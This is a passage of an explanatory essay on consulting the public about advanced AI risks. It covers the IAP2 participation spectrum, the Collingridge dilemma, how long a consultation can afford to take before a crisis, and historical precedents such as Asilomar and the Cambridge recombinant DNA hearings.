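# Consulting the Public on Advanced AI Risks: Timing, Methods and the Effect of Alarming News Coverage

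## What public consultation on AI risk means

Public consultation means an authority or company asking people outside it for their views, in an organised way, before it decides something. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and politicians have wanted governments and AI companies to consult the public on advanced AI risks. These are large-scale harms from highly capable AI, such as people losing control of the systems, someone using them for a catastrophic attack, or a few companies or states using them to gain extreme power. Much of the argument is about timing. A crisis, meaning an event that forces decisions about AI within days or weeks, would leave little room for public discussion, so anyone who wants the public's view may have to seek it beforehand. But nobody knows a technology's effects early on, and by the time people do, the technology is hard to change. This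 is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

### The decisions, and who takes them now

Nobody can build highly capable AI without risk, so someone has to decide what chance of disaster is acceptable in exchange for benefits such as new medicines or faster growth. Better forecasts would help with that decision, but they cannot determine how much danger is too much. A closely related decision is whether to slow or stop development. By August 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* In November, Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, went further, calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls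 to Halt AI Race Grow*. Two other questions are what AI systems should never be allowed to do and who should set those limits. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, would put both directly to the public.

At present company executives and heads of government take most of these decisions. Two examples fell on the same day, 30 November 2026.

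Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research on more capable ones. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* rightly called the measures unilateral. A critical newsletter, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date and that Anthropic alone judges when its safety work is good enough to continue. The delay may be welcome, but that arrangement seems odd. Anthropic set the rules for Claude's conduct in much the same way. In January 2026 it published a new "constitution" for the model, which, by Landemore's account, a small internal team wrote with input from Claude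 and a handful of outside experts.

In London, meanwhile, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement built on four guardrails. He had consulted the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of two AI companies before speaking. The guardrails do mention the public. They call for people and governments to be told about the risks, and for people to be able to feel confident about AI. President Trump, by contrast, posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

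Political leaders such as Burnham and Trump answer to voters, at least eventually, and elected governments settle most questions without consulting the public separately. Executives at companies such as Anthropic don't answer to an electorate.

### How much say the public gets

"Consultation" can mean anything from a leaflet to a binding vote. These forms are usually classified using the Spectrum of Public Participation, a five-level scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2). Three American practitioners, Marty Rozelle, Lewis Michaelson and Doug Sarno, developed the scale, and IAP2 officially launched it in 1998. IAP2 (2014) gives each level a goal and a promise to the public. The example methods below come from an older copy of the IAP2 spectrum and from the City of Raleigh's *IAP2 Spectrum Explained*.

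| Level | What the organiser sets out to do | What it promises | Example methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give people balanced, objective information | To keep them informed | Fact sheets, websites, open houses |
| Consult | Get feedback on analysis, options or decisions | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the input influenced the decision | Public comment, surveys, focus groups |
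| Involve | Work with people throughout, so as to understand and consider their concerns | To reflect those concerns directly in the options, and report back | Workshops, deliberative polls |
| Collaborate | Share every part of the work, including drawing up options and picking one | To build people's advice into the decision as far as possible | Citizen advisory committees, consensus-building |
| Empower | Leave the final decision to the public | To carry out what the public decides | Citizens' juries, ballots |

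The organiser gives up the decision only at the last level. "As far as possible" is a generous promise, but the organiser judges what is possible. IAP2's "Consult" is also narrower than the everyday word, which covers most of the middle of the table. "Consult" also requires organisers to tell people what difference they made, a duty that is easily forgotten.

The promise made to the public determines the level of participation, whatever method is used. Raleigh lists citizens' juries under Empower, but a jury only gives advice if a minister may ignore its report. A higher level is not always better. IAP2 treats different levels as legitimate depending on the goals, time and resources available, which matters for AI because time may be the scarcest of the three.

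Consultations run by companies are harder to place on the IAP2 scale. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans for principles that an AI model should follow, and trained a model on the result. Training a model on people's answers goes beyond collecting feedback, but Anthropic alone decided what to do next. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, published in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, dismisses such projects as dressed-up "market research". More fundamentally, it objects that companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether anyone should build it. The IAP2 scale does not capture this problem, because an organiser could give the public full control over a decision that is only minor.

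The scale may soon change. IAP2 (2026) surveyed practitioners internationally until 17 June, and a working group sent the association its final recommendations in late July. JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), by a consultant who took part in the discussions, explains that "Inform" would cease to be a level, because one-way information gives people no influence over a decision. "Consult" would become "Providing Input", because "consult" has legal weight in many countries. IAP2 had not yet approved the recommendations when the consultant wrote. If it accepts them, telling the public about AI risks, as Burnham's guardrails require, would no longer count as participation.

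### The main methods

An opinion poll asks fixed questions of a sample that resembles the population. It is quick and reaches people who would never attend a meeting, but respondents answer on the spot. Frazier (2026) argues in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls on AI regulation give only a broad indication of how the public would judge a particular proposal.

An open call for comment invites anyone to send in views by a deadline. Its weakness is that officials hear only from people who choose to respond, and these can be few. In 2023 a British minister, asked how the government had involved the public in AI policy, cited two consultations with a little over 400 responses each, according to City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan*.

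A citizens' assembly is a group of usually 40 to 150 people whom organisers choose by lottery (sortition), normally adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Members learn about the issue, deliberate and make recommendations over several days or months. Deliberation here means discussion in which participants receive information, hear opposing arguments and give reasons before they reach a view. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites an OECD count of nearly 600 deliberations based on random selection over two decades. A deliberative poll is similar, but it surveys a random sample before and after discussion and reports the change in opinion instead of asking the group for joint recommendations.

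Online consultation gathers views through a website, an app or a chatbot, sometimes from very large numbers of people. One well-known tool, Polis, lets participants vote on one another's short statements and uses machine learning to find points that otherwise divided groups agree on. Taiwan used Polis in 2015 when deciding how to regulate Uber.

A referendum puts one question to every voter, and the result may bind the government. Organisers can combine it with the other methods. For example, Irish assemblies considered marriage equality after 2012 and abortion after 2016, and referendums on both followed.

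### What counts as an informed debate

Almost everyone who favours consultation wants the public to be "informed", but they often leave the word undefined. Researchers can define it using five things they can measure.

Factual knowledge is the simplest outcome to measure. Organisers quiz participants before and after the exercise, ideally alongside a comparison group that took no part, and count correct answers. A quiz on advanced AI can test whether people know what current systems have done, what the law requires, and that specialists disagree. It cannot mark answers to "how likely is catastrophe?" as correct, because experts disagree about that question. Even the AI Security Institute, while warning that AI could outrun human control, told Burnham that it remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global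 action*.

A person can know many facts and still have heard only one side, so the range of arguments heard is separate from factual knowledge. Researchers can count the distinct arguments in a transcript, or ask participants to write down the best case against their own position. They can also code whether speakers give reasons for what they want, and whether they reply to other people's reasons or only repeat their own.

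The stability of an opinion takes time to check. If a person's answer flips when an interviewer rewords the question or calls back a month later, the person probably didn't have much of an opinion to begin with. Consultation should seek considered opinions, the views people hold after learning about an issue and discussing it. These should last longer than first answers to a pollster. They need not be permanent, since a person who changes position because a new model does something alarming may be reasoning well.

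Polarisation is the distance between opposing camps. Researchers can track it by comparing the average answers of, for example, supporters of rival parties before and after the consultation. A narrower gap is usually welcome, but polarisation is the easiest of the five measures to misread. The gap can narrow by the same amount whether participants persuaded one another or received a one-sided briefing, so the result means little without the measure of arguments heard.

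### Why consult at all

One reason to consult the public is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them. The International Parliament Engagement Network's *Guide on Public Consultations published* states this as a principle of democracy. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* applies it to AI, arguing that technology companies, experts or politicians alone cannot resolve the dilemmas because they are political. Many people seem to agree. In a 2020 survey by a University of Wisconsin–Madison group, reported in The Conversation in 2023, 64.6% of American adults thought the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology, and only 27.8% thought scientists should be able to do their research without consulting the public.

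Another argument for consultation is that the public's knowledge and values improve the decision, because ordinary people know things about their own work and lives that officials do not, and they raise questions that specialists miss. The Wisconsin group quotes the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who warned that good science will not produce the right answers if societies fail to ask the questions people care about. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes that the public set values and priorities and experts work out the means. There is little direct evidence on this for AI. The model that Anthropic trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers in some areas than its standard model, which Landemore takes as proof that public input can make a model better. This is a useful result about chatbots, but it has little bearing on whether the public would choose well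 on loss of control.

The last reason is that people more readily accept a decision they helped to shape, even one they dislike. Rose cites figures from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, that put citizens' trust at 9% in 2014 and 70% in 2020, after the government introduced online consultation and other changes. Tang led much of that work, and over the same years Taiwan changed its ruling party and came through the start of the pandemic with very few deaths, so it is unclear how much of the rise consultation explains.

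Scholars often divide the reasons for consulting the public into normative (people have a right to a say), substantive (consultation improves decisions) and instrumental (it wins acceptance). Each implies a different test of success. The normative test is who took part and whether the decision was still open. The substantive test compares the outcome with what officials would have done anyway. The instrumental test is whether the public accepts the result, which is the easiest to fake because a company could in principle win acceptance with an exercise that changed nothing.

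### How the calls grew, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus both urged the US Congress to create an agency to regulate AI. A month later, Landemore and colleagues complained that neither had mentioned the public, and called for a global deliberation under United Nations authority, with local assemblies alongside it. By then OpenAI had launched a grant programme for experiments in democratic input, and it later funded ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants.

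In November 2023, Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. At a fringe event in London, speakers from two organisations that promote citizens' assemblies argued for one on AI, according to Context's *Britain's AI Summit*. The public could take part in the government's own preparations only through question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn. Little had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025. Patel and Wilson (2025) later regretted how few public voices the debate had included, in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*

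Up to this point, the demand came mostly from specialists in public participation. A petition asking the British government to hold a national assembly on AI and enact everything it recommended, which would be the Empower level in full, closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures (Parallel Parliament, *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*).

In 2026 public anger about AI grew faster than public interest in assemblies. Rose wrote in June that companies and governments had treated the early experiments as extras, separate from real decisions, and that rising anxiety had now made public input a practical need. By then assemblies and panels on AI were under way in places such as Utah and Snohomish County, Washington. In July a coalition of civil-society groups, the Citizens' Track on AI, published recommendations for building citizen deliberation into the UN's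 talks on AI governance. The same month more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement urging economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act. The statement included no role for the public, and neither had Altman's and Marcus's proposals three years earlier. Landemore responded in August with a plan for a worldwide consultation in three tiers, the fastest of which would run through AI companies' chatbots.

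The requests also became more pointed. The 2023 proposals were about setting boundaries and a bill of rights for AI. In September 2026, Landemore (2026) and Tang called in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* for a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, to consider how fast development should go. By late November, Burnham was calling it "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI (its importance to people compared with other issues) had grown since July. Obsolete had by then asked Amodei more bluntly whether any public, in an assembly or a referendum on the scale of Brexit, would choose to let AI systems improve themselves.

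## Arguments for and against consulting before a crisis

The citizens' assembly that Landemore and Tang proposed would advise on the pace of AI development before anyone knows the effects of a faster pace. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, explained in 1980 why such decisions are difficult.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge argued that society can control a technology fairly easily in its early stages, but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

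Many writers cite the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that few of them engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, which contains an answer. He wanted society to favour choices that it could correct quickly and cheaply, rather than rely on better forecasts. This meant keeping several options open and avoiding large fixed costs wherever nobody knew what a mistake would cost to fix. He listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology, and found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. He also thought that debate about a technology should continue for as long as possible, even after the technology had become entrenched.

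Collingridge's warning signs apply to some parts of AI more than others. Data centres show most of them. A model that a company runs on its own computers is much more flexible, because the company can retrain or withdraw it within weeks. But if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall them. By Collingridge's standard, the decision to publish weights needs early discussion far more than a chatbot's conversational style does.

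Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology would affect, or how to give them any influence. His account also overlooks the possibility that time may not bring the missing knowledge. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the tension between knowledge and control is not only a matter of timing, and that other scholars have rightly put more weight on uncertainty itself.

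### Moving engagement upstream

In *See-through Science*, a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos, Wilsdon and Willis (2004) argued that public engagement should move "upstream", while a technology is still in research and before anyone has settled on products or taken sides. They thought the government had held its national debate on GM crops too late to change anything, and they wanted engagement on nanotechnology to start earlier.

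Consulting the public earlier also changes what people discuss. Wilsdon and Willis argue that late consultations mostly ask whether a technology is safe, while early ones can ask who owns it, who benefits from it and whether anyone needs it. *Opening up nanotechnology dialogue with the publics* similarly argues that organisers cannot simply use an existing method sooner, because upstream engagement involves a new set of questions. *Insights for inclusive upstream engagement with migrant farmworkers in agriculture* (2026) says that engagement often turns into educating or convincing people once officials have taken the key decisions. In AI, Obsolete complained that company consultations ask how a chatbot should behave rather than whether companies should automate AI research at all.

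Wilsdon and Willis attached a condition to early engagement, which was that it must be connected to the choices of scientists, companies or ministers. Earlier attempts had mostly failed, they argued, because nobody made that connection, and holding a consultation sooner does not fix this. Demos itself seems to have grown less sure of the idea. *Uncertainties about public engagement*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, describes the tone of Demos's follow-up report as much more uncertain than that of the confident original.

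### The case for early consultation, premise by premise

The argument for consulting early on advanced AI risks has four premises:

- Crises compress decisions, so nobody will have time to consult once one begins.
- Emergency measures tend to persist, so a rushed choice may last for decades.
- People can settle their values before experts settle the facts, so an early consultation has something to work with.
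- Interests harden with time, so the public's answer matters less the later it comes.

They are not equally sound.

Crises force governments to decide quickly, though this is partly true by definition, since an event that left time for discussion would not count as a crisis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States took 45 days to adopt the Patriot Act, which gave the state broad new powers of surveillance and detention. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) uses this to illustrate the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by using emergency powers to reassert their authority. A three-month consultation that began on the day of the attacks would have reported about six weeks after the law passed. But AI may not produce a crisis. If power gradually concentrated in a few companies over a decade, for example, there would be time to consult along the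 way. The speed of decisions in a crisis is therefore a reason to prepare for sudden events, but it doesn't show that the public must settle every question about AI in advance.

The evidence that emergency measures persist is more mixed. Cremer and Kemp point out that the Patriot Act still broadly underpins American surveillance, and that the threat of sudden nuclear war left the president able to order a launch alone. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions saw more deaths, even allowing for the severity and size of the disaster. The causation could easily run the other way, because a government that is coping badly may use more powers. Cremer and Kemp also hand-picked their historical cases, and most countries lifted their Covid lockdowns within two or three years. A plausible explanation for the difference is that voters felt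 lockdowns every day, whereas few people notice surveillance or launch authority. If that is right, emergency monitoring of who uses large amounts of computing power might well become permanent, while a ban on a popular chatbot probably would not.

The Wisconsin researchers writing in The Conversation think that technical questions about what AI can do are only a small part of the problem, and that it is more urgent to decide what people should use it for. People may be able to settle some of their values before the facts are in, because some values don't seem to depend on forecasts. Someone who doesn't know what the next model will be able to do can still decide that no company should make an irreversible choice for everyone without outside approval. Collingridge's tests are of this type, since they judge a decision by whether society can reverse it and don't require predicting its effects.

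Other values depend on facts. How much risk of disaster a person would accept for a cure for cancer surely depends on how likely the cure is, and few people have weighed such a choice. In one survey study that Cremer and Kemp review, the overlap between the public's intuitions and experts' arguments about extinction depended heavily on how the researchers framed the questions. An early consultation is therefore likely to do better if it asks for conditional answers, such as "if a model can copy itself to other computers, stop until outsiders have checked it", rather than a single figure for acceptable risk. Governments could use such answers to set early-warning triggers, which are agreed signs that set off a planned response.

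The best-supported premise is that interests become entrenched as a technology develops. Wilsdon and Willis cite American electricity, which began with Thomas Edison's small plants in individual New York homes and offices. Edison lost a fight for investment, a central grid became the norm, and anyone who now wants small-scale renewable power has to change planning, land use and building design as well as the technology. Collingridge argued that competition makes the problem worse, because rivals work on improving the same design and stop looking for alternatives. Interests in chatbots are clearly entrenched already. By Landemore's account, ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. AI that conducts AI research without people is arguably still at an earlier stage, although companies are moving towards it quickly.

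Commitments to a technology can also weaken. The United States tried to extend the monsoon as a weapon in the Vietnam War, and Cremer and Kemp note that a 1976 convention against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research. The case is encouraging but perhaps not a close parallel to AI, since weather weapons were never used by huge numbers of people, as AI is.

### Objections and replies

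Early consultation asks people about something most of them have barely considered, so their answers may just reflect how the issue is framed. Wilsdon and Willis concede that organisers can steer a consultation towards the result they want through their choice of participants, questions and information, sometimes without meaning to. Their remedy is to let the public help choose the questions, which helps, but somebody still has to pick the experts and write the briefing. An inexpensive check would be to give two randomly chosen groups different but equally fair introductions to the same issue. If the groups reach similar conclusions after deliberation, the introductions probably didn't produce them. If they diverge, officials should treat both results as provisional. Waiting for a crisis doesn't avoid the problem, because the crisis will also affect how people see the question, and far more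 strongly.

Lyall and Tait (2019) argue in *Beyond the Limits to Governance* that early debate can reinforce a negative picture of a technology, because people are bad at foreseeing where research will lead. They cite critics who say that upstream engagement presents very uncertain prospects as if they were imminent and known. Early debate also shifts influence from industry and professional bodies to activist groups, while ordinary citizens may still go unheard. Joyce Tait, who studies the governance of the life sciences at Edinburgh, had earlier warned in *The governance of science* (2010) that decisions would come to vary with shifts in opinion after the latest events, amplified by media campaigns. These concerns grew out of the dispute over GM crops, in which many European governments refused approved crops although Tait saw no evidence that they caused harm. *Governance of Innovative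 Technologies*, a set of slides on the same dispute, calls it bad practice to use regulation to soothe public fears instead of dealing with real risks.

Much of this critique applies to open processes in which participants choose themselves. Selecting participants by lot (sortition) stops campaigners from packing an assembly, though they can still campaign outside it. Early consultation also doesn't have to aim for consensus, which Lyall and Tait think is often impossible, because an assembly can report how its members divided and why. Tait's own remedy is "rules for engagement" that set standards for the quality and breadth of evidence, which amounts to a case for better consultation.

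Early debate about advanced AI could lock in mistaken fears or, just as easily, false reassurance. Tait could call fears about approved GM crops mistaken because people had grown and eaten the crops for years. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI far more capable than today's, so nobody can be sure which fears are mistaken. Planning a second round of consultation from the start would limit the damage from either error and fit Collingridge's view that debate should continue.

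Another worry is that publicity could be dangerous. If a government tells its citizens that advanced AI may decide the balance of power, they may well demand that it build the technology faster. "Europe 2031", a June 2026 essay described by Landemore, warned that Europe would face irrelevance unless it turned its AI policy around by the end of the summer. Fear of falling behind is evidently a common response to forecasts of powerful AI, though this essay did not come from a citizens' panel. A consultation on catastrophic misuse could also give useful details to would-be attackers, but this seems manageable, because participants can say how much risk of an engineered pandemic they would tolerate without learning how to make one. Secrecy has drawbacks too. Cremer and Kemp doubt that American nuclear secrecy did much to prevent the spread of weapons, and think it eroded democratic control of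 the military. And by late 2026, with a prime minister publicly warning about loss of control, one more consultation would add little to the publicity.

Democracies also consult the public through elections. Lyall and Tait warn that other forms of consultation can diminish accountability, because interested parties end up negotiating compromises outside parliament. They suggest that enthusiasm for participation has gone too far if it neglects the legitimate role of elected politicians. This is a persuasive argument against giving an assembly the final decision, but a much weaker one against asking for advice that ministers can reject. Elections combine AI with tax, health and every other issue, so a government learns very little from a vote about how fast the public thinks AI development should go. The objection also hardly applies to decisions that companies make.

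Finally, some people would leave risk to specialists. *Open Engagement* (2010) reports that many scientists do not accept that members of the public without scientific expertise should be involved in decisions about scientific matters. They are right about some questions. An assembly should not estimate whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, for example. But specialists also make mistakes in their own fields. Genus and Stirling cite the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. His findings came to determine a threshold for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong.

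Specialists have also decided how much danger to accept, which forecasts cannot settle. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) objected that the people in charge of experimental facilities chose which scientists to consult, and that those scientists applied their own standards of acceptable catastrophe. Such standards may differ from public opinion, and even from the opinion of experts in risk analysis. The Wisconsin group interviewed almost 2,200 AI researchers in 2022, and 75.9% did not think society was prepared for AI's potential effects. Rose's idea that the public should set priorities and experts work out the means is sensible, but the two roles are hard to separate because specialists also decide what counts as a catastrophe.

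### Who decides about extinction risk

This is the main subject of *Democratising Risk*. When Cremer and Kemp released the original version in 2021, Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were criticising their own field.

They criticize the beliefs on which, they argue, other researchers founded the study of existential risk. They call these beliefs the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism (the view that there is value in humans becoming something more than human), total utilitarianism (the view that the right act produces the most total well-being, including that of people who do not yet exist) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future can matter most in choosing what to do now). On this approach, existential catastrophes include both extinction and any permanent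 failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. If humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress, that would count as an existential catastrophe, as would its extinction in a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, so total utilitarians must be a smaller group still. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they argue that the definition affects policy. A techno-utopian must treat a permanent halt to advanced AI as an existential catastrophe, while an ordinary citizen might think it prudent. An expert who advises on "reducing existential risk" has therefore already taken a side on a question that everyone should have a say in. Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies to examine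 such recommendations, and a wider pool of citizens to approve them, before anyone acts on them.

Supporters of consulting the public argue that the future of the species is a communal project, so excluding anyone's views needs a compelling reason. They also argue that diverse groups make better judgements, citing Hong and Page's result that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a more uniform group of individually better ones. That result supports their case less than it appears to, because the problem-solvers in the model all agree on what would count as a better answer, while people who disagree about whether to halt AI often disagree about that too.

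The remaining argument, that democracy works as a fail-safe, is the most convincing. Ordinary citizens would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia, even if a calculation supported it. The public would only have to refuse extreme measures, which doesn't require wisdom about AI. A longtermist could fairly reply that living voters may neglect future generations, who have no vote, but a small group of experts has no mandate from those generations either.

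Consulting the public before a crisis could help guard against the abuse of emergency powers. Cremer and Kemp call existential risk the perfect excuse for the "Stomp Reflex", the tendency of governments to abuse such powers when facing a threat, since fear of extinction could justify almost any of them. If citizens have already said which powers they would accept, parliaments and courts have a standard to hold a frightened government to.

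### How long a consultation can afford to take

Even someone who accepts all this has to choose between a quick consultation and a thorough one. A simple calculation shows what is at stake, using illustrative numbers rather than forecasts.

Suppose a crisis has a constant 30% chance of occurring each year, so the chance of getting through t years without one is 0.7^t. A three-month consultation then has about a 91% chance (0.7^0.25) of finishing before a crisis, and an 18-month citizens' assembly has about a 59% chance (0.7^1.5). If results are useful only when they arrive before the crisis, the assembly's result must be worth at least 1.56 times as much as the consultation's to justify the wait.

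The 30% could be far too high or too low. Nobody forecasts crises in quite this sense, but several groups forecast the AI capabilities that might cause one. One of them, the AI Futures Project, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 since the group published its forecasting model three months earlier. The group's next update shortened its forecasts slightly again. By November, every forecaster in its latest update expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers, a more demanding milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Other researchers expect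 these milestones much later.

In the table, a short forecast means a 50% chance of a crisis by the end of 2027, and a long forecast means a 50% chance by about 2040.

| Assumed chance of a crisis each year | Three-month consultation finishes first | 18-month assembly finishes first | How much more the assembly's result must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (long forecast) | 99% | 93% | 1.07 times |
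| 30% (illustrative case) | 91% | 59% | 1.56 times |
| 50% (short forecast) | 84% | 35% | 2.38 times |

If the long forecast is right, there is almost no reason to hurry, and the assembly is the better choice even if its result is only slightly more valuable. If the short forecast is right, the assembly will probably finish too late, so its result has to be well over twice as valuable as the quick consultation's. Someone who gives each forecast an even chance of being right should expect the quick consultation to finish before the crisis 91% of the time and the assembly 64%, so the assembly's result has to be about 1.4 times as valuable. Forecasts also shift while organisers plan. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in about three months, which is not much less than the assembly would take. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March, a mid-January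 forecast of AI's software abilities already looked clearly too conservative.

Whether an assembly's result is worth 1.56 or 2.38 times a quick consultation's depends mostly on how bad the quick one is. Landemore would start with the chatbot consultation because time may be short, but acknowledges its weaknesses. The users may not represent humanity, the models that summarise their answers tend to understate the world's moral diversity, and the companies that own the models would control the process. Slower deliberation would add human arguments, an independent record and a wider range of views. If the quick consultation mainly records how people responded to the wording, its result may be worth so little that the assembly's exceeds even the highest threshold in the table. If the wording pushed people towards the wrong answer, the quick result could be worse than none. On a simple question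 that people already understand, though, the assembly might add hardly anything.

The calculation also undervalues the assembly by treating an unfinished one as worthless. In the illustrative case, an interim report after six months would have a probability of 0.7^0.5, or about 84%, of coming out before the crisis. However, the calculation overstates the assembly's chance of finishing in time, because it ignores the months that governments usually need to find money and recruit members. Every month of preparation lowers the odds for either method.

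Governments can run both a quick consultation and an assembly. If both start on the same day, the illustrative case gives a 91% chance of having at least the quick result in time and a 59% chance of having both. If the assembly waits for the quick consultation to finish so that it can build on the answers, the chance of having its result in time falls only to about 54%. Landemore's plan works roughly this way, with later stages free to amend or replace the earlier ones. The main drawbacks are the expense and the risk that officials treat the quick answer as final and lose interest in the better one.

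If the chance of a crisis is 5% a year, the average wait for one is nearly 20 years, and advice from 2027 would be badly out of date by then. Organisers who expect slow progress have time for the thorough method, but they would have to repeat it every few years.

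## Technologies debated before they were in wide use

People have tried early consultation on other technologies, so the arguments can be checked against what happened. The public debated recombinant DNA in the 1970s, nanotechnology in the 2000s and mitochondrial donation in the 2010s, while most of the work was still in laboratories. The debates on recombinant DNA and mitochondrial donation resulted in laws, while those on nanotechnology mostly resulted in reports.

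### Asilomar, 1975

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining DNA from different organisms. Scientists in the field were the first to raise the alarm about it. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how in 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who planned to combine bacterial genes with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack worried that the virus's genes could end up in a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee recommended that researchers put off certain risky experiments and hold a conference on the hazards, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014).

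Scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to discuss recombinant DNA. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, puts the attendance at some 150, mostly American scientists, with a few people from companies and government agencies and 16 journalists. Apart from the journalists, the public had no part in the meeting. The agenda was also narrow. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* gives the purpose as reviewing scientific progress and discussing potential biohazards. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, reports that Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had sent the participants an open letter insisting that decisions on such matters needed public participation.

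The scientists agreed to resume work with safeguards matched to the risk of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, issued guidelines on this basis, ranking laboratories from P1, with the fewest physical precautions, to P4, with airlocks and changing rooms.

Many scientists still regard Asilomar as a model, and in 2017 AI researchers met at the same conference centre to draw up principles for their own field. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the meeting's real legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation. But it failed to settle the matter outside the scientific community, and Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during most of the dispute, counted half a decade of recriminations afterwards.

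### The Cambridge hearings and the review board

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a crowded city. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local paper, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and hardly anyone came. On 8 June the Boston Phoenix ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, called public hearings. The consultation therefore began with alarming news coverage, although the newspaper was reporting a real dispute among Harvard's biologists.

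The city council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July. Vellucci warned that "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. When councillors asked scientists whether there was zero risk, the scientists replied with probabilities, which were poorly received, according to Cambridge Day. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard had arranged the speakers on both sides. At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended. Work that the NIH considered less dangerous continued. The council also asked for a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards.

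The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members and explained how in a letter of 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the others. He also rejected a panel of scientists. The question had reached the city only because scientists disagreed, and he doubted he could find experts without preconceived views.

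Accounts differ on how many people served. The letter from the City of Cambridge lists nine. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that the chairman, the city's health commissioner, then gave up his vote over a possible conflict of interest. That left eight voting members, four men and four women, which fits the paper's remark that the sexes were equally represented. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, a report for Harvard's student newspaper, also gives eight. Cambridge Day gives seven, which seems to be a mistake.

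The members included a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital, a specialist in infectious diseases and two former city councillors. None did recombinant DNA research. Sullivan had picked people already active in the city's public life, so they were hardly a cross-section of Cambridge. A modern citizens' assembly would choose its members by lottery. He also didn't entirely avoid partisans. According to Scheffler, Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University, was aligned with Science for the People.

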